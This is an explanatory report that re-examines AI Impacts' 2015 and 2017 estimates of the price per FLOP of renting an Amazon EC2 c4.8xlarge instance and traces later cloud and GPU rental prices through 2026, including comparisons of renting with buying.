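# The price per FLOP of computing rented from Amazon EC2: AI Impacts' figures and what followed

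## How AI Impacts priced computing power on Amazon EC2

Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), run by the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computers over the internet by the hour. It opened in 2006 with a single kind of machine, according to AWS's *The New M4 Instance Type*. Amazon publishes its prices, so anyone can work out what a given amount of computing costs to rent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, has done this twice, in April 2015 and October 2017, and the second price it calculated was roughly half the first.

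Forecasters want prices for computing because large AI systems need enormous amounts of arithmetic, and the cost of arithmetic affects when anyone can afford them. AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing* discusses when the hardware for an AI mind might become cheap. The EC2 figures were a small part of that work. AI Impacts wanted current prices to check against its long-run trend data, and it looked at rented computers alongside processors, graphics chips and supercomputers. Its pages and wiki index contain no trend line for EC2, only two price readings for one type of machine.

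Both readings first appeared on the same web page, AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015). AI Impacts published the page in April 2015, later rewrote it with figures from October and November 2017, and then moved the older research to a separate page, *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018).

AI Impacts priced computing power by the GFLOPS-hour. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed, and one GFLOPS is a billion operations per second. A GFLOPS-hour is the work a computer does by running at that speed for an hour, which is 3.6 trillion FLOP (a billion a second for 3,600 seconds).

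EC2 customers rent instances, which are virtual computers sold in named types. The on-demand price is the hourly list price with no commitment. The reserved price is a lower hourly rate for customers who commit to one or three years, and AWS gives its largest discount to customers who pay for the whole term upfront.

One way to compare the price of buying a chip with the price of renting one by the hour is to amortise the purchase, which means spreading its price over the hours the hardware is likely to be in use. AI Impacts assumed three years, or 26,280 hours. A chip that costs $3 per GFLOPS then costs about $0.00011 per GFLOPS-hour. Alternatively, multiplying an hourly rent by 26,280 gives a three-year cost to compare with a purchase price.

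### The calculation

AI Impacts began by choosing the c4.8xlarge, which in 2015 was Amazon's largest instance optimised for computing performance rather than, say, memory. AWS (2015) had announced it that January with 36 virtual processors and 60 GiB of memory, at an on-demand price of $1.856 an hour in Virginia and Oregon. The virtual processors run on 18 physical cores of an Intel Xeon, an ordinary server processor. The instance has no graphics chip, which matters a good deal when comparing it with bought hardware.

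For the price, AI Impacts used the cheapest rate for a long rental with no extra features, which it described both times as the rate for three years paid upfront. This rate was $1.1653 an hour in April 2015, or about $30,600 for the full term, and $0.621 an hour in October 2017, or about $16,300.

AI Impacts took its speed figure from Geekbench, a program that times a computer on a set of tasks and lets users upload their scores. One user had reported 97.5 GFLOPS for a c4.8xlarge on DGEMM, a test that multiplies large matrices in double precision (64 bits per number). AI Impacts used the score for all cores, since the rental price covers all of them. It preferred DGEMM because LINPACK, the standard benchmark for supercomputers, relies heavily on the same operation. Scores on Geekbench's other tasks ranged from 46 to 199 GFLOPS on the same type of instance.

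For 2015, dividing the hourly price of $1.1653 by 97.5 GFLOPS gives about $0.012 per GFLOPS-hour, or about $315 per GFLOPS over three years (26,280 hours). For 2017, dividing $0.621 by 97.5 gives about $0.0064 per GFLOPS-hour, or about $167 per GFLOPS over three years. Dividing the 3.6 trillion FLOP in a GFLOPS-hour by its price gives the number of FLOP that a dollar buys.

| | April 2015 | October 2017 |
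|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate for a c4.8xlarge | $1.1653 | $0.621 |
| Assumed speed | 97.5 GFLOPS | 97.5 GFLOPS |
| Price per GFLOPS-hour | $0.012 | $0.0064 |
| Price per GFLOPS over three years | $315 | $167 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Three-year price as AI Impacts printed it | $316 | $158 |

AI Impacts used the 2015 speed again in 2017, so the whole 47% fall in price comes from the hourly rate. An error in the Geekbench score would make both prices wrong by the same factor without changing the percentage fall, whereas an error in either hourly rate would change it.

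### Was the 2015 rate really for three years?

The 2015 rate is somewhat suspect because it is only 37% below the on-demand price that Amazon had announced three months earlier. That is a small discount for a customer who pays for three years in advance, and it looks much more like a discount for one year. Alestic's *Before You Buy Amazon EC2 (New) Reserved Instances* (2014), published a few months before AI Impacts took its reading, found that the one-year options for a smaller instance, the c3.2xlarge, saved from 30% with nothing paid upfront to 41% with everything paid upfront.

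Later prices for the c4.8xlarge fit the same pattern. Holori's price calculator, *AWS c4.8xlarge Price*, listed the instance at $1.591 an hour on demand in June 2026. With nothing paid upfront, customers got 37% off for a one-year commitment and 55% off for three years. The 2017 rate of $0.621 is 61% below the $1.591 price, about the discount one would expect for three years paid fully in advance.

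Amazon's announcements support this. The company cut C4 prices by 5% in June 2015, although the cut to reserved prices applied only to one-year terms. Barr (2016), in *Happy New Year*, announced another 5% cut to both on-demand and reserved prices. At the end of that year, AWS's *EC2 Price Reduction (C4, M4, and T2 Instances)* (2016) announced cuts of up to 5% in Virginia. Three cuts of 5% take $1.856 to $1.591, exactly the on-demand price that Holori lists, so these three seem to account for the whole fall in that price. In May 2017 AWS also lowered reserved prices for C4 customers who paid nothing upfront or held convertible reservations (ones they could exchange for other instance types), but it did not lower the standard all-upfront rate that AI Impacts used.

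The announced cuts total 10% to 14%, depending on whether the first one applied, but the three-year rate of $0.621 an hour is 47% below the $1.1653 that AI Impacts recorded in April 2015. If only the announced cuts had changed the price, the April 2015 rate would have been $0.69 to $0.72 an hour. That is about $0.007 per GFLOPS-hour, or $185 to $195 per GFLOPS over three years.

This is an inference from discounts, and the gap could have other explanations. AI Impacts did not record which region or operating system its prices were for, and both affect what Amazon charges. Amazon may also have lowered its three-year rates without announcing it. Still, the simplest explanation is that AI Impacts copied a one-year rate in 2015 and a three-year rate in 2017. If so, most of the apparent halving comes from comparing two different contracts.

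### How fast the instance was

AI Impacts wrote in 2015 that it did not know how reliable the Geekbench reports behind its speed figure were. By 2017 it had noticed that different versions of Geekbench gave results that differed by a factor of five.

The score of 97.5 GFLOPS was normal for that test. Another user's run from August 2016 reached 95.7 GFLOPS on the same task (Geekbench, 2016). A further run is listed only in points, which convert to about 105 GFLOPS at the first run's ratio of points to speed. Speed varied more between tasks than between users. In the August 2016 run, the slowest task, an image-sharpening filter, ran at 46.3 GFLOPS, while matrix multiplication in single precision (32 bits to a number) reached 186.6. Someone who needed only single precision could therefore have rated the same instance as nearly twice as fast, and its price per FLOP as about half as high.

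A bigger difficulty is that Geekbench used rather little of the processor's capacity. Mohammadi and Bazhirov (2017), in *Comparative benchmarking of cloud computing vendors with High Performance Linpack*, ran LINPACK, which solves a very large system of linear equations, on the same type of instance, also in double precision. A single c4.8xlarge reached 530 GFLOPS in its default setting, in which each physical core appears to software as two, and 640 GFLOPS with that feature switched off. The theoretical peak, calculated from the chip's specifications, was 820 GFLOPS.

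These speeds are between five and seven times the 97.5 that AI Impacts used. AI Impacts had guessed that LINPACK and DGEMM results would differ by around 10%, based on a presentation in which LINPACK ran at 89% and 95% of DGEMM speed. That is reasonable when both programs are well tuned to the hardware, but Geekbench's code probably didn't use most of the circuits that let the processor do several operations at once. In the August 2016 Geekbench run, a single core did 5.71 billion operations a second, or about two per tick of its 2.9 GHz clock. The peak figure works out at nearly 16 per tick.

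Using the LINPACK speeds instead of 97.5 GFLOPS lowers the 2017 price to between $0.0010 and $0.0012 per GFLOPS-hour. At that price, one GFLOPS for three years costs $26 to $31, and a dollar buys 3.1 to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The 2015 three-year price, at the rate AI Impacts recorded, falls to between $48 and $58. These are probably better estimates of what a customer with well-written software paid.

These figures apply to one instance working alone, but a large job needs many. When Mohammadi and Bazhirov linked 32 instances, the group ran only 16 to 17 times as fast as one, because passing data between machines took so much time. Each instance then contributed 270 to 336 GFLOPS. The price of useful arithmetic therefore about doubles at that scale, but it stays well below AI Impacts' figure.

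AI Impacts allowed for errors of this kind in 2017. It gave a main price of $0.0063 per GFLOPS-hour and an optimistic price of $0.00032, which is 20 times lower. A factor of 2 allows for the possibility that Amazon had improved the hardware it rented under the same name since 2015. AI Impacts thought Geekbench was unlikely to have understated the speed by more than an order of magnitude, so it allowed another factor of 10 for that.

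The first allowance was probably unnecessary. The August 2016 run lists an Intel Xeon E5-2666 v3, a Haswell-generation processor, and Holori's 2026 listing still gives the same number of virtual processors and the same memory as Amazon's 2015 announcement. The second allowance was sound, since LINPACK results show an understatement of five to seven times. For this instance, the optimistic price is therefore about three or four times too low, and the main price is about six times too high.

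### What the figures leave out, and some slips

AI Impacts did not count spot prices, the fluctuating rates at which Amazon sells spare capacity that it can take back at short notice. Spot prices can be much lower than list prices. In June 2026, according to Holori, the spot price of a c4.8xlarge in Virginia averaged $0.65 an hour over a day, compared with $1.591 on demand. That spot average is close to the 2017 rate for a three-year commitment, but spot capacity requires no such commitment.

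AI Impacts also did not price any other provider directly. In 2015 it looked at an informal comparison of three, based on how much each charged to complete a set of Java programs. Their prices ranged from just under half of Amazon's to just above it. AI Impacts concluded that a cheap price for rented computing was closer to $0.006 per GFLOPS-hour, or $160 per GFLOPS over three years. This evidence is thin, since Java programs are a poor guide to the speed of matrix arithmetic. The summary of the 2015 research still gives $160 as the cost of computing as a service and leaves out the $316 that AI Impacts had calculated for EC2.

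AI Impacts' summary table for 2017 lists the cloud at $158 per GFLOPS, although its own inputs give $167. Multiplying 26,280 hours by $0.006 gives $158, so perhaps somebody rounded $0.0063 down before multiplying, or perhaps the figure was carried over from the low estimate of 2015. A reader who compares the two summaries will find $160 in 2015 and $158 in 2017, and could easily conclude that the price of renting barely changed. But the underlying EC2 price fell from $315 to $167 when calculated the same way for both years.

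Some of the other discrepancies are trivial. The $316 for 2015 matches the result of using a rounded $0.012 and years of 365.25 days, and the figure given as $0.0063 should have been rounded to $0.0064.

The 2017 figures for bought graphics chips contain a larger error. AI Impacts gave a price of $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS, which it amortised over three years to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ dollars per GFLOPS-hour. Dividing by the 26,280 hours in three years gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the printed range is ten times too low. The 2015 research converts the same $3 correctly. The error does not affect the EC2 prices, but dividing them by the printed range makes renting look ten times more expensive relative to buying than AI Impacts' data imply.

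## How fast the rental price has fallen, and its rise in 2026

AI Impacts (2017) wrote only that the price of cloud computing "appears to have roughly halved" since 2015. It did not fit a trend line or give a yearly rate, so anyone who wants a rate for EC2 has to calculate it from the two prices. Cloud prices mattered little to its study of hardware trends, because renting seemed so much more expensive than buying that hardware costs might have little influence on rent.

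### The rate implied by two prices

The price fell from $1.1653 an hour in April 2015 to $0.621 on 5 October 2017, a factor of 1.88 in about two and a half years. If it fell by the same percentage every year, it fell by about 22% a year (1.88^(−1/2.5) ≈ 0.78). At this rate the price halves every 2.75 years, and its tenfold time (the number of years it takes to fall to a tenth) is about 9 years.

Two prices are too few to show how reliable this rate is, because a line through two points fits both exactly and leaves no scatter from which to estimate an error. A steady decline would also look the same as a single sudden cut. AI Impacts took its first price "around April 2015", but being a month out would change the halving time by only about a month. A mistake in either hourly rate could change it by many years.

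The 22% also doesn't reflect any improvement in hardware, since AI Impacts used the same speed figure for both years. A customer who switched to a newer, better instance in 2017 could have seen their price per FLOP fall faster than the rate suggests.

The rate would have been a very poor forecast. The on-demand price of a c4.8xlarge stayed at the $1.591 an hour AWS had set in December 2016, whereas a fall of 22% a year from October 2017 would have cut it by almost 90% by June 2026. RunsOn, which lists EC2 prices by region, gives the same price of $1.591 for Ohio.

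### Did the price really halve?

Other prices for the c4.8xlarge fell much less than the one AI Impacts recorded. The on-demand price fell 14% between the two readings, or about 6% a year. One-year reserved prices probably fell by about as much. The announced cuts to three-year prices were even smaller, because AWS (2015) excluded three-year prices from the June 2015 reduction.

The size of the 2015 discount already suggested that AI Impacts had copied a one-year rate by mistake, and a price list for Ireland in Back4App's *The Database Hub* supports this. A customer there could reserve a c4.8xlarge for one year by paying $5,168 upfront and then $0.59 an hour. With the upfront payment spread over the year's 8,760 hours, the total is $1.18 an hour, 35% below the on-demand price of $1.811. AI Impacts' 2015 rate was 37% below on-demand, about what one would expect if the customer paid for the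 whole year upfront and got a slightly larger discount.

The mistake would have been easy to make, because AWS printed an "effective hourly" price for its reserved contracts, with any advance payment spread over the term. One-year and three-year rates therefore looked alike on the page except for their headings.

A mislabelled one-year rate still seems the likelier explanation, but the point is unsettled. AI Impacts stated that the 2015 price was for "the same arrangement" as the 2017 one. The Irish list is also undated and evidently later than April 2015, since it includes a kind of exchangeable reservation that Amazon introduced in 2016, and discounts may have been different earlier. Amazon's own price list from the time would help to check this, but an archived copy of the pricing page from May 2016 has only the explanatory text, without the price tables.

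The answer greatly affects the trend. The table shows the rate calculated from each pair of prices.

| Price of a c4.8xlarge | April 2015 | October 2017 | Fall per year | Halving time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year rate as AI Impacts recorded it | $1.1653 | $0.621 | 22% | 2.75 years | 9 years |
| Three-year rate if only announced cuts changed it | $0.69 to $0.72 | $0.621 | 4% to 6% | 11 to 17 years | 37 to 56 years |
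| On-demand price | $1.856 | $1.591 | 6% | 11 years | 37 years |

### Ten years of new instances

*Cloudspecs* (2026), by Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis of the Technical University of Munich, covers a much longer period. They collected the specifications, release dates and prices of Amazon's instances as of October 2025, and compared what a dollar buys on machines released over the previous ten years. They used on-demand prices in Virginia. They reasoned that these prices overstate what many customers pay but don't distort comparisons between machines, because discounts for long commitments are broadly similar across instance types.

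For ordinary processors, they ran three benchmarks on successive families of compute-optimised instances, using the C4 family that AI Impacts had priced as the baseline. On SPECint 2017, a standard set of programs that work mainly with whole numbers, the best recent instances did about three times as much work per dollar as the C4. Much of that gain came from Graviton, a line of processors that Amazon designs. Without Graviton, the gain was closer to two times. On the other two benchmarks, both database tests, work per dollar improved by 2 to 2.5 times.

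This is slow by historical standards. Performance per dollar used to double about every two years, which would have multiplied it by 32 over the decade. To check whether Amazon was keeping the savings, Steinert and colleagues also looked at the list prices of AMD's server processors from 2017 to 2025. Performance per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.7, much as it did on Amazon's AMD instances. They concluded that ordinary server processors had stopped getting cheaper quickly everywhere, not just in the cloud.

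Graphics chips (GPUs) and other accelerators improved faster. Steinert and colleagues compared 32-bit FLOP per dollar, using the speeds in the chips' specifications. Their baseline was Amazon's P3 instances, which were released in October 2017 and use Nvidia's V100. G6e instances, released 6.8 years later in August 2024, use Nvidia's L40S and provide 4.7 times as many FLOP per dollar as P3. Trn2 instances, released in December 2024, 7.1 years after P3, use Amazon's own Trainium2 chip and provide 15.7 times as many.

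| Comparison | Gain per dollar | Period | Fall in price per unit of work, per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 to the best processors | 3 times | 10 years | 10% | 21 years |
| C4 to the best processors, without Graviton | 2 times | 10 years | 7% | 33 years |
| P3 to G6e | 4.7 times | 6.8 years | 20% | 10 years |
| P3 to Trn2 | 15.7 times | 7.1 years | 32% | 6 years |

These yearly rates also come from pairs of endpoints, so they have no error estimates. The two processor rows use SPECint, which tests whole-number work, so they don't measure the price of FLOP. The accelerator rows do, but at theoretical peak and in 32-bit precision. Most AI work now uses 16 bits or fewer, for which these chips have separate and much faster circuits, so a comparison at 16 bits could give quite different ratios.

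Steinert and colleagues' processor figures use prices from October 2025, long after the C4 had become 14% cheaper than at its launch. For a customer who started with a C4 at its original price in January 2015, the gain is about 3.5 times rather than three, so the price of a given amount of work fell by 12% a year.

Nearly all of the improvement came from new instance types. Amazon tends to introduce a better machine and leave the price of the old one unchanged, so customers benefit only if they switch to the new machine. AI Impacts, by contrast, measured the change in the price of a fixed machine. The 22% a year and the rates from *Cloudspecs* therefore can't be joined into one series, even though both start with a C4.

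Steinert and colleagues also wrote, incorrectly, that Amazon had not lowered the on-demand price of any instance since 2018. In June 2025, Amazon cut on-demand prices by 33% for instances with Nvidia's A100 chip, 44% for the P5, which uses the H100, and 25% for the P5en, which uses the H200 (AWS, *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025). They most likely meant only ordinary instances, since the statement appears in the description of their main analysis, which excludes GPUs. The flat price of the c4.8xlarge is consistent with that reading. The mistake doesn't affect the accelerator comparisons above, because none of them uses an instance whose price Amazon cut in 2025.

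Comparing prices at only two dates can be misleading. The 2025 cuts lowered the price of a P5 by 44% between May and June, with no change in the hardware. That fall is nearly as large as the one AI Impacts found over two and a half years.

### Amazon's price rises in 2026

Rents for AI chips then rose. Amazon raised the price of Capacity Blocks, which let customers reserve GPUs for a fixed period and pay in advance. According to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, a reservation can last from a day to several weeks, and large organisations mostly use the service to train AI models.

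In January 2026 Amazon raised several of these prices by about 15%. In most regions, a P5e instance, which has eight H200 chips, went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, and a P5en, which has the same chips and faster networking, went from $36.18 to $41.61. A second rise of about 20% followed in July. The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* reported that Amazon had confirmed it. The two rises together took the P5e to $47.76 an hour, 38% above its price at the end of 2025.

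The rises were not uniform. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a P5 with eight H100s in the United States at $41.528 an hour in August 2026, or $5.19 per chip. The same page includes a worked example from March 2025 priced at $31.464, so the rent had risen 32% in 17 months. (A decline of 22% a year would have lowered it by 30% over the same period.) In Tokyo, London and several other places outside the United States, the August price was $37.76, exactly 20% above the March 2025 example. It looks as though the January rise did not apply to the H100, and American customers then paid an extra 10% in the summer.

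In Northern California, however, the price of one instance, the P5e, fell in 2026. ITPro reported a January price of $49.75 there, well above the rate elsewhere, but by August AWS charged $47.76, the same as in other regions.

The July increase excluded Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to Newsquawk's *AWS (AMZN) is raising the price for its AI workload rental service*, which relayed a report in The Information. Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s AWS raises prices on its EC2 Capacity Blocks GPU-reservation service* (2026) noted that Amazon stressed that the rise affected one way of buying and that it would keep fixed prices on others. Amazon explained that it updates Capacity Block prices "periodically based on supply and demand", as quoted by the Miami Herald (2026).

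This makes Capacity Block prices a better guide to scarcity than on-demand prices, which can stay the same while machines become hard to get. In the autumn, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that its large committed capacity was mostly sold out through 2027, with part of 2028 already allocated. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) says that Amazon was keeping some capacity back for on-demand customers, but that users still reported trouble getting even ordinary EC2 instances.

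### Rents elsewhere

Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI, also announced higher pay-as-you-go rates for some Nvidia chips from 1 October 2026, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. The amounts are less certain, because *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* (2026), Zhao Ying's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, took them from a screenshot circulating on X. It showed the H100 rising from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, the H200 from $4.50 to $5.40, and the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, from $7.15 to $8.50. Zhao also relayed an investor's account of auctions in which Nebius's customers bid 15% to 20% above its highest list price for Blackwell chips.

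Market indices give lower rents for the H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed rentals from neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) stood at $2.74 per chip-hour on 16 October. The index had fallen 1.8% in a week but risen 4.6% in 30 days. The article also reported a separate mid-October survey of advertised on-demand rates, which had a provisional median of $3.53, based on 36 prices from 34 providers.

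The completed rentals covered only neoclouds and gave more weight to larger deals, while the advertised median counted each listed rate once, so the $0.79 difference doesn't mean that customers were negotiating 22% off the advertised price. EconoTimes did not say who compiled either figure, which makes them hard to check. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page advertises daily rental indices for the H100, H200 and B200, but it gives no readings that would confirm the October numbers. Its H100 index covers both neoclouds and the largest cloud companies.

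Rents were still rising for some chips at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, up 4.7% in a week. The H100 and H200 also rose that week, while the more powerful B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. The prices are "implied", which suggests someone derived them from other market data, so they deserve less trust than a record of completed rentals.

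| Chip | Amazon Capacity Blocks, US, August 2026 | Nebius, before October 2026 | Nebius, from October 2026 | Market readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $5.19 | $3.85 | $4.50 | $2.74 completed, $3.53 advertised (October) |
| H200 | $5.97 to $6.87 | $4.50 | $5.40 | |
| B200 | $10.58 to $12.87 | $7.15 | $8.50 | $9.52 implied (28 November) |

Amazon's H100 price is almost twice the index of completed rentals, so its rates are a poor measure of the cheapest computing on offer. However, both moved in broadly the same direction in 2026.

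### Rent per chip and price per FLOP

These prices are all rents per chip. A chip's rent can rise while the price per FLOP falls, provided customers can move to a newer chip that performs more operations per dollar. Nvidia lists the B200's theoretical peak at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against about 990 trillion for the H100. A FLOP therefore costs less on the B200 wherever that chip rents for less than about 2.3 times as much as the H100.

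At Nebius's October rates, a B200 cost 1.9 times as much as an H100, but each FLOP at peak cost about 17% less on the B200. A customer who switched from an H100 at the old rate of $3.85 to a B200 at the new rate of $8.50 would have paid about 3% less per FLOP, despite the price rise.

Customers of Amazon's Capacity Blocks could avoid less of the price increase by switching chips. In ordinary eight-chip instances in the United States, AWS charged about 2.4 times as much for a B200 as for an H100, though the B200 is slightly less than 2.4 times as fast. B200s cost less, at $10.582 an hour each, in UltraServers, linked systems of 36 or 72 chips that Amazon offered only in Dallas. That is about twice the H100's rent, so each FLOP at peak cost about 10% less than on an H100. The much older A100, at $1.475 an hour, was also about 10% cheaper per FLOP than the H100. Even so, the price of computing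 on Nvidia chips in Capacity Blocks rose. A customer who rented H100s in March 2025 and B200s in August 2026 paid about 18% more per FLOP at peak for the B200s in an UltraServer, and about 38% more in an ordinary instance.

The main exception was Trainium2, which Amazon rented for $2.235 an hour. By Amazon's specifications, it has about two-thirds of an H100's peak 16-bit speed for 43% of the rent, so it costs roughly 36% less per FLOP. However, customers have to adapt their software to Amazon's chip to get that price.

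## Why renting looked hundreds of times dearer than buying

AI Impacts' 2017 prices made renting look far more expensive than buying. AI Impacts estimated that computing on a purchased GPU cost $3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per GFLOPS-hour over three years of use. Its main EC2 price was about 1,900 times higher, and its optimistic one about 90 times higher. It accepted that rental prices cover more than hardware, but doubted that the extra costs could multiply the price by a hundred or a thousand. In early 2018, AI Impacts wrote in reply to a comment on its trend page that it was still puzzled that cloud prices were so high.

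Most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. The EC2 price was based on a user's measurement of an ordinary processor's speed, while the GPU prices were based on theoretical peak speeds. The rent also covered a working computer in a data centre, while the purchase price covered only a graphics card.

The gap had also grown because AI Impacts' estimate of GPU prices had fallen sharply. In 2015 it priced GPUs at about $3 per GFLOPS, which made EC2 roughly 100 times more expensive. By 2017 EC2's price had halved, but the new GPU figure was only $0.09 per GFLOPS. AI Impacts didn't believe that GPUs had improved nearly that much in two years, and blamed error and noise. If it had kept the $3 estimate, the 2017 gap would have been about 56 times.

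### Renting faster chips

AI Impacts also published a much lower rental price, for Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for machine learning and began renting to the public in February 2018. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* used Google's figures of $6.50 an hour for up to 180 TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second, or thousands of GFLOPS). Three years' rent comes to about $171,000, or $0.95 per GFLOPS. That is about 1/175 of the EC2 figure and about 11 times the figure for the bought GPU.

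AI Impacts listed TPUs separately from cloud computing in its price summary and counted them among the cheapest computing it knew of. It therefore called cloud computing uncompetitive even though one of its lowest prices was for a cloud rental. Google had not made clear what kind of arithmetic the 180 TFLOPS referred to. It was probably 16-bit multiplication, which needs far less circuitry than the 64-bit arithmetic behind the EC2 figure, so the chip's design doesn't account for all of the difference in price.

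Amazon was also renting out GPUs by then, although AI Impacts did not price them. Amazon launched its P2 instances in September 2016. The largest had eight Nvidia K80 cards and cost $14.40 an hour on demand or $6.80 reserved, according to AIwire's *AWS Beats Azure to K80 General Availability* (2016). Amazon gave that instance's peak single-precision speed as 70 TFLOPS.

P3 instances followed in October 2017, the month of AI Impacts' second EC2 reading. ServeTheHome's *Amazon AWS EC2 P3 Instances with NVIDIA Tesla V100* reported at the launch that the largest had eight V100s and cost $24.48 an hour on demand. Amazon (2017) put that instance's peak at 125 TFLOPS in single precision, or about 1,000 in mixed precision, where the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and can add the results in 32 bits.

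AWS's *Amazon EC2 P3 Instances*, a later price list, gives a three-year rate of $8.39 an hour. AWS had cut three-year rates by 15% in most regions in December 2018, so the rate at launch was probably about $9.87, or 60% below the on-demand price. Paying upfront for a full year cost $136,601, or 36% below on-demand. That is close to the 37% discount in AI Impacts' 2015 rate, which is one more reason to suspect that the 2015 rate was a one-year price.

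The table converts these rents into prices per GFLOPS over three years, all at theoretical peak.

| Rented machine | Arithmetic | Peak, TFLOPS | On demand | Three-year commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c4.8xlarge, October 2017 | Single precision | 1.6 | $25 | $10 |
| P2, eight K80 cards, 2016 | Single precision | 70 | $5.41 | $2.55 |
| P3, eight V100s, October 2017 | Single precision | 125 | $5.15 | $2.08 |
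| P3, eight V100s, October 2017 | Mixed precision | 1,000 | $0.64 | $0.26 |
| Google TPU, February 2018 | Not stated | 180 | $0.95 | |

### What remains of the gap

The c4.8xlarge has a peak of 820 GFLOPS in double precision, 8.4 times the Geekbench score that AI Impacts used, and about twice that in single precision. Using peak performance instead of the Geekbench score, and single precision instead of double, reduces the gap from a factor of 1,900 to about 110. Renting V100s instead of an ordinary processor reduces it by another factor of 4.8, to 23.

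Most of the remaining gap comes from the price of data-centre equipment. AI Impacts took its GPU prices largely from lists of GeForce and Radeon gaming cards, and counted only the card's recommended price, leaving out the processor that a GPU needs to work. ServeTheHome estimated that a server with eight V100s, along with power, cooling and networking, would cost just under $160,000. That is $1.28 per GFLOPS, 14 times AI Impacts' figure for a bought GPU. Renting the equivalent P3 instance for three years cost about $259,000, or 1.6 times as much as the server.

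| Change to AI Impacts' comparison | Gap shrinks by a factor of | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,900 |
| Rate the c4.8xlarge at its peak speed | 8.4 | 220 |
| Use single precision for both | 2 | 110 |
| Rent V100s instead of an ordinary processor | 4.8 | 23 |
| Buy a V100 server instead of a cheap graphics card | 14 | 1.6 |

The corrections in the individual rows are less certain than the final gap of 1.6. AI Impacts did not show how it reached $3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is three times the price implied by its cheapest card at peak speed. It may already have allowed for GPUs running below their peak. If so, the first correction is too large and the last one too small, but the final gap stays the same because both prices are for V100s.

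That final figure depends on one website's estimate, made when the price of a V100 server was still only rumoured. The $160,000 also may not cover three years of electricity. If it doesn't, the real premium for renting was smaller.

The result is similar for ordinary processors. In April 2015 AI Impacts found an Intel Xeon E5-2699, which has 18 cores like the c4.8xlarge, on sale for $5,190. It estimated that a complete server cost about 36% more than its processors, and that electricity for three years cost $694. Buying and powering a server would therefore cost about $7,750 over three years, compared with $16,300 to rent a c4.8xlarge for the same period at the 2017 rate. Renting was about twice as expensive by this estimate, though it compares a 2015 purchase price with a 2017 rental price.

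Customers did not get slower machines by renting, either. Mohammadi and Bazhirov ran the same LINPACK test on Edison, a supercomputer at an American research centre, and one of its 24-core nodes reached 380 GFLOPS, compared with 530 to 640 for a single c4.8xlarge. Edison's 32 nodes ran 27 times as fast as one, a much larger speedup than linked EC2 instances achieved, so groups of 32 ended up at about the same speed.

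Buyers of the largest systems did get a much better price. AI Impacts put top supercomputers at about $3 per GFLOPS, based on measured speeds, while the c4.8xlarge cost $26 to $31 per GFLOPS on LINPACK. Some of those supercomputers contained GPUs or similar chips, so different hardware again explains part of the roughly tenfold gap.

A premium of 1.6 to 2 times seems quite plausible, since it has to cover buildings, staff, machines standing idle between customers and Amazon's profit. Amazon doesn't publish a breakdown. At $24.48 an hour, $160,000 pays for about 6,500 hours of a P3 instance, or a quarter of the hours in three years. A customer who would have used their own machine less than that would have paid less by renting on demand.

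AI Impacts had set cloud prices aside partly because hardware seemed too small a share of the rent to influence how rents changed over time. On these figures, the V100 server accounts for about 60% of the three-year rent and 25% of the on-demand rent, so hardware prices should have a large effect on at least the three-year rent.

### How fast purchase prices have fallen

Over the long run, computing has become cheaper much faster than EC2's rents suggest. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimated that the amount of computing a dollar could buy had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century. A 2001 study by the economist William Nordhaus, which AI Impacts drew on, found that performance per dollar grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s but by around 80% a year in the 1980s and 1990s.

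The four-year figure is mostly based on instructions per second, a broader measure of a processor's speed than FLOPS. The only FLOPS data behind it came from a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called dubious. For FLOPS since the 1940s, AI Impacts preferred an estimate of 7.7 years for a tenfold improvement, from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

When AI Impacts looked at recent GPUs in 2017, progress seemed to have slowed. Peak single-precision speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. As a check, AI Impacts collected old copies of a list of good-value GPUs from Passmark, a company that publishes benchmark scores, and tracked the 95th percentile to avoid unusual prices. This showed a tenfold increase every 12 years. Katja Grace (2017) of AI Impacts was cautious about the result, pointing out that long-run trends can be visible even in very bad data because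 they cover ten or fifteen factors of ten, while noise could hide a few years of progress.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) used much more data (38,138 prices for 352 GPUs) and excluded rented GPUs. It again followed the cheapest hardware after removing the lowest 5% of prices. The price per FLOPS was falling at a rate of tenfold in about 17 years for single precision, 10 years for half precision (16 bits per number) and 5 years for half-precision fused multiply-adds. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step, which counts as two operations.

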